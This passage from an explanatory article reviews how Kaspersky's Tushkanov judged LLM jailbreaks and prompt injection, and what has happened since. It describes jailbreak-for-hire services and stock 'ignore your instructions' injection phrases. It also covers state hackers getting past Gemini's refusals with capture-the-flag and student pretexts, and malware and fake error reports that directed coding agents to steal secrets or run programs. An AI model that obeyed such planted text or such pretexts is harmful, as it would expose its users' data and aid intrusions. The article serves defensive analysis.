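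According to Ciancaglini and Sancho, criminals still went to this trouble instead of downloading a model and removing its refusals because the uncensored models people could run at home were weaker than a modified Gemini. ReliaQuest, another security company, adds that criminals who build their own tools face the same problems as any other developer, such as running costs, hallucinations and poor reliability, which makes it cheaper to misuse a model that someone else has spent billions on.

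That leaves the sellers dependent on companies that want to block them. A developer can patch the jailbreak or close the account, and OpenAI stopped three services by retiring two old models. The sellers therefore need a steady supply of new jailbreaks and accounts. Sophos' *AI in the underground* describes criminals selling API keys, the codes that let a program use a model and charge the use to an account. Rapid7 (2026) lists hijacked keys along with stolen accounts, packs of prompts and Telegram bots. A jailbreak service needs both prompts and accounts, so two of the three kinds of goods that Kaspersky counted in 2023 have become supplies for the third.

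The most valuable brand name is still WormGPT. Rapid7 says it has become a generic dark-web trademark for unrestricted AI. Hackread reported in 2025 that the security company Cato had found new versions running on jailbroken Grok and Mixtral models. Ciancaglini and Sancho reported that the operators of one website using a variant of the name were asking for investment and claimed to have raised more than $3 million from 147 investors. They were still checking the claim and suspected it might be another deception.

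Prices have not changed much. Lin and colleagues found monthly subscriptions of up to $199 in 2023, and Group-IB's *Weaponized AI* (2026) puts subscriptions to malicious chatbots at $30 to $200 a month. Xanthorox is more expensive, but not by enough to suggest that its buyers were getting something very different.

The number of posts is much harder to follow over time, because each security company counts different things in different places:

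- KELA found that discussions of jailbreaking rose by 52% in 2024 and mentions of malicious AI tools by 219%, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Dark Web Mentions of Malicious AI Tools Spike 200%*.
- Halcyon found 38 posts mentioning AI crime tools in December 2025 and 1,486 in February 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*. Its sample covered 77 Telegram channels, 20 forums and five markets.
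- Group-IB counted 251 posts about exploiting language models, most of them aimed at OpenAI's.
- BI.ZONE's *Dark AI* (2026) describes the subject as appearing only sporadically, in isolated posts, before 2025.

BI.ZONE's description is hard to reconcile with Kaspersky's 3,000 posts in 2023, unless the two companies defined the subject quite differently. Halcyon's figures imply a 39-fold rise in two months. Interest in AI crime may well have grown over the winter, but the jump could also come from a few sellers posting the same advertisement in many places, which Kaspersky had already seen with accounts. All these companies sell protection against the activity they are counting. Most of them agree that talk increased after 2023, which is believable, but none of their growth rates deserves much weight.

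Researchers who read the posts instead of counting them describe a slower change. A year after its first study of the forums, Sophos found many criminals still sceptical, with a slight shift towards using AI (*Cybercriminals still not fully on board the AI train (yet)*). In a more recent article, Sophos described AI as a prominent topic but had not been able to validate many of the criminals' claims. In *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*, Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) still treated AI as an innovation in the early stages of spreading among cybercriminals.

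The largest body of evidence comes from researchers at the universities of Edinburgh, Cambridge and Strathclyde, who searched a database of more than 100 million posts from criminal forums. The University of Edinburgh's *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals* reports that most people posting lacked the skills or resources to do anything very new with AI. Criminals used it most successfully to hide patterns that defenders look for and to run social media bots that harassed women and made money from fraud.

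## How serious Tushkanov thought the threat was

Kaspersky treated jailbreaks in 2023 and prompt injection in 2024 as small threats, mainly because the systems of the time could do little besides write text. Tushkanov's few statements under his own name in those years are consistent with that view. Models have since gained the abilities that Kaspersky said could make these threats more serious.

### The argument of May 2023

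The article on jailbreaks that Kaspersky published in May 2023, which Tushkanov may or may not have written, made its case in three steps:

1. People mostly jailbroke chatbots for entertainment. The usual test was to get instructions for something obviously illegal, such as stealing a car.
2. Models learned mostly from the internet, so a search engine could find almost anything a jailbreak might get out of them.
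3. A successful jailbreak therefore gave its user very little, and the threat was "theoretical for the time being".

Kaspersky named three changes that could make the threat real. Companies were building LLMs into more services. Models were starting to get tools, such as the ability to send email, and would soon be reading data from outside.

Together, these changes could turn the user into the victim. Someone who works hard to get a dirty joke out of a chatbot only gets what they wanted, but an assistant that reads a stranger's email containing a jailbreak might act against its user. Kaspersky thought it futile to predict what would happen next, but wanted researchers to study such risks early.

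Tushkanov's "double-edged sword" remark appeared in forecasts that Kaspersky published that December. He said that AI strengthened defences but also helped attackers "craft more sophisticated assaults", without saying which effect was larger. The forecasts themselves, like the Securelist report that Tushkanov co-signed that month, expressed doubt that AI would change much soon, on the grounds that defenders would use the same tools as criminals or better ones.

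The reasoning relies on the two sides' gains roughly cancelling out. That may be true on average but not for every victim, since a school with no security staff, for example, gains nothing from defensive tools it hasn't bought.

One of Kaspersky's other forecasts has held up well. The company expected new weaknesses where LLMs interacted with ordinary software, and said developers would have to study safeguards such as requiring users to approve an agent's actions.

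### The search for real injections in 2024

By August 2024 several chatbots could search the web, so they were already reading pages written by strangers. Kaspersky researchers investigated whether anyone was exploiting this and published their results on Securelist.

They searched for stock phrases that tell a model to ignore or disregard its earlier instructions. On the open internet they used Google, DuckDuckGo and Mojeek, and searched some sites individually. They also went through Kaspersky's own collection of scam web pages and its email database. This gave them just under a thousand pages containing the wording, and they sorted the ones they judged to be injections into four groups:

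- **Job applications.** Applicants hid requests in their résumés for praise or a place in the next round, sometimes in tiny type or off the edge of the page. Some people advertising freelance work set traps of their own, with instructions that would make a bot reply like a pirate.
- **Advertising.** The home page of a data-processing product contained text telling chatbots to recommend it passionately.
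- **Protest.** Opponents of generative AI put instructions on their websites and profiles, usually in plain sight. A Brazilian artist forbade models to use the page and demanded that they translate alternate sentences into French. The researchers assumed that most of these messages were really for human visitors.
- **Insult.** Social media users told suspected bots to drop their instructions and write a poem about tangerines, for example. The phrase became a meme that summer, and people even seemed to use it against human opponents in political arguments.

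The researchers found no spam email or scam page that used an injection for malicious purposes. Others had already shown in experiments that injections could steal data from email or help an attacker break out of the isolated environment where an agent runs. But the Kaspersky team judged the serious threat "largely theoretical due to the limited capabilities of existing LLM systems". Like the May 2023 verdict, this one would stop being true as the systems improved.

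The job applications were the best warning of what might follow. Applicants cheated because they had a strong reason to and recruiters already used LLMs heavily. The researchers thought similar problems might appear in other fields as LLMs spread.

They left out injections in images or with disguised wording because both are hard to detect. Their method was also more likely to catch amateurs, since it could find only people who used the well-known phrases, and an attacker hoping to avoid notice would not use them. The search of the scam collection found nothing, which is decent evidence that ordinary scammers hadn't adopted the technique but little evidence about careful attackers.

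Kaspersky made more of the findings in its press release, announcing "a growing trend". The researchers had taken a single snapshot, and the only growth they showed was in Google searches for the phrase. Kaspersky also said they had found no malicious use for financial gain, which is true only if advertisers and job applicants who deceive a system for money don't count as malicious. In the release, Tushkanov called indirect injection "a novel vulnerability" that needed robust safeguards, but he didn't say how serious he thought it was.

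The study recommended filtering a model's inputs and outputs, but acknowledged that no filter gives complete protection. It also recommended limiting what LLM-based systems can do by themselves and handling untrusted text manually where necessary. Limits on the system are more robust than filters because they still help after an injection gets through.

### Where the search-engine argument weakens

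The comparison with a search engine works well for facts. A model that recites a published recipe for something dangerous does little more than save the reader some time. In December 2023, Tushkanov and his co-authors made the same point about most hacking advice.

It is weaker when the user wants a task done. A search engine can find a debugging tutorial, but it can't debug a criminal's program.

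Attackers have obtained this kind of help from Gemini, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025). A group linked to China asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a system the group had already compromised, and Gemini declined. The group then claimed to be playing in a capture-the-flag contest, a hacking practice competition, and got useful information. After that, it used the same excuse for many of its requests, including some about phishing and about web shells, programs that let an intruder control a web server.

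An Iranian group that had previously relied on public tools posed as a student finishing a university project, or as someone writing a paper, while it researched custom malware. It also asked for help with a script that contained its command server's address and an encryption key, and this exposure helped Google disrupt the campaign.

These pretexts closely resemble the 2023 jailbreaks that presented a conversation as a developers' test. The people using them were state-backed hackers who wanted help with a particular target or program. Google Threat Intelligence Group pointed out that the same questions would be harmless coming from a real contestant, so the model had little basis for telling the two apart. Neither the entertainment step nor the search-engine step of Kaspersky's argument covers these hackers.

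It is less clear how useful this help was. BI.ZONE analysed more than 7,400 underground posts about AI for its June 2026 study and found that over 77% concerned ways around the restrictions on public models. The code people got this way usually contained errors and failed to run, though skilled attackers could combine the fragments into something that worked. Jailbreaks therefore seem to have saved the most work for people who could already have written the code themselves.

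Some malware now queries a language model while it is running. PROMPTFLUX, which Google's team found in June 2025, uses Gemini to rewrite its own code and evade antivirus software, much as a forum member had proposed in 2023. PROMPTFLUX was still experimental and could not compromise a victim's machine. The Russian state-backed group APT28 used a more developed program, PROMPTSTEAL, against Ukraine. It queried an open model for commands to gather system information and copy documents. Those requests resemble routine computer administration, so they probably needed no jailbreak.

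### Agents with a command line

One protest message the researchers found in 2024 told any system reading it to delete every file on its computer. They took it as a joke. It would work only on an LLM with internet access and full command-line rights, a scenario they thought "too naive".

Coding agents now come close to it. Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026) describes how tools such as Claude Code and Codex can change files, run commands, install software and connect to outside services. Developers often let them work without approving each action. An agent can be dangerous without full control of the machine, because its user's access rights may be enough to reach passwords and private files.

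Attackers took advantage of this in August 2025, a year after the study. They published doctored versions of Nx, a set of programming tools, which looked for AI agents on each machine where someone installed them. The malware told any agent it found to search for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets, with the usual requests for approval switched off. The attack as a whole exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations. The malware was already running and gave the agents their instructions directly, so this was not an indirect injection. It had to wait while the agents worked. The agents sometimes refused, so their safety training was still of some use.

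An experiment called AgentJacking was closer to what Kaspersky had imagined in 2023. The researchers sent fake error reports to Sentry, a service that collects such reports from websites and apps without checking who sent them. Each report included an instruction to run a supposed diagnostic program. Agents belonging to more than a hundred companies ran the program, which only contacted the researchers' server.

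The LLM was inside a business service, had tools and read outside data, so all three conditions from May 2023 were present. The injected text in Kaspersky's worst case contained a jailbreak, but none was needed here. A plausible instruction could be enough, because running a diagnostic is a normal job for a coding agent and nothing in its safety training would make it refuse. Better training against harmful requests would therefore not have fixed the problem, but requiring approval before the agent installed anything might have.

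Prompt injection on public websites has changed too. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* covers two reports from spring 2026, one by Google and one by the security company Forcepoint. Google searched an archive that adds two to three billion pages a month, excluding social media. Both companies still found plenty of pranks, but they also found attempts to steal keys and redirect payments. One page contained the full details of a PayPal transaction, with steps for any agent able to make payments. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious injections between November 2025 and February 2026.

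Google classified instructions to delete a user's files as malicious, although Kaspersky had treated a similar message as a joke. The people writing these messages may be no more serious than they were in 2024, but some of the systems that read them can now delete files.

Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, though Forcepoint saw the same templates on several sites and suspected organised tooling. Kaspersky noted in July 2026 that confirmed compromises through such pages "remain scarce", and that an injection on a page doesn't prove any agent followed it. Part of the 2024 verdict therefore still holds for public websites, where successful attacks are hard to find even though malicious attempts are now common.

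### Attackers with agents of their own

Kaspersky's 2023 scenario involved the victim's own assistant. Attackers now also run agents themselves, and in November 2026 Kaspersky published an analysis of a campaign against educational institutions in Africa and Latin America. Zorz (2026) summarises the campaign in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*.

The attackers broke in by hand through a database server, spent about a day looking around and then did nothing for two weeks. They then installed a small program that ran commands from an LLM on their own server. The LLM planned the steps and wrote the commands, working through an open-source security-testing tool called CyberStrikeAI. Within two minutes it had secured its access and examined the machine, and it spent about the next five hours mapping the network. A few days later it moved to other machines, collected passwords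 and exported a database in less than an hour. The attackers had administrator accounts for the whole network three to four days after they installed the program.

Zorz reports that CrowdStrike described a much larger operation, in which a Chinese-linked espionage group the company calls Vapor Panda used agents against more than 200 organisations in 11 days. CrowdStrike confirmed that the group had been active inside nine of them, a better measure of the damage than the number of targets. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek, and a human stepped in at decision points.

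The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026) also reports that Microsoft linked CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruder planted web shells on three servers within 13 minutes. Coker (2026) reports in *3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* that attackers who combined human and AI work stole financial data from a group of UK schools in September 2026.

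These attacks are better evidence about how criminals use AI than about jailbreaks. Professionals use tools like CyberStrikeAI to test their clients' defences with permission, so even without a jailbreak, a model might reasonably give them many of the commands a criminal needs.

They also leave Kaspersky's 2023 scepticism partly intact. CrowdStrike found the agents' techniques familiar, and THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same finding from research released in August, in which AI added speed and scale without replacing the methods defenders already faced. But speed alone matters a good deal, because a security team that needs a day to respond to an alarm may cope with an intruder who takes a week but not with one who takes an hour.

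BI.ZONE went further in June and concluded that full automation of attacks was not yet attainable. It found that the most advanced systems on criminal forums could plan a whole attack, but that the plan tended to fail if the operator couldn't interpret the results and move each stage along. The campaign that Kaspersky analysed partly fits this description. People chose the targets and broke in, but the LLM then handled a long stretch of the attack. BI.ZONE was also judging the tools that criminals were trading in the first half of 2026, rather than testing the strongest models.

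Nobody can say with much confidence how common such attacks are. BI.ZONE reported a 93% rise in AI-assisted targeted attacks in 2025, but according to Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026), it is difficult in practice to prove that an attacker used AI. One case was unusual because the attacker had left their development framework on a device that Sophos could access. The known cases may therefore over-represent careless attackers.

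### Tushkanov's later statements

Tushkanov returned to prompt injection in a Kaspersky webinar, *AI Agents vs. Prompt Injections*. The webinar's announcement is undated, but it mentions EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in June 2025. It describes LLM-based applications as "brittle" even as companies give them more critical tasks and more autonomy, and it cites EchoLeak as a case where injection led to a significant privacy breach. This is a much more serious assessment than "largely theoretical", though Microsoft said that EchoLeak had affected no customers. Tushkanov may not have written the announcement, which also promotes a Kaspersky training course on LLM security.

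Tushkanov's contribution to Kaspersky's predictions for 2026 was mostly about defence. CIO Africa's *AI cybersecurity predictions for 2026* prints his full quotation, in which he acknowledged that attackers use AI tools and then discussed security teams. He expected agents to scan a company's systems continuously, find weaknesses and gather background on incidents, so that specialists could spend their time making decisions instead of searching for data.

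IT-Online printed Kaspersky's bolder prediction, that AI would support attackers through most stages of an attack, directly above Tushkanov's comments. The campaign Kaspersky analysed in November bore out that prediction. Tushkanov's own forecast was about how defenders would work, and he didn't say whether he still held the doubts published under his name in 2023.
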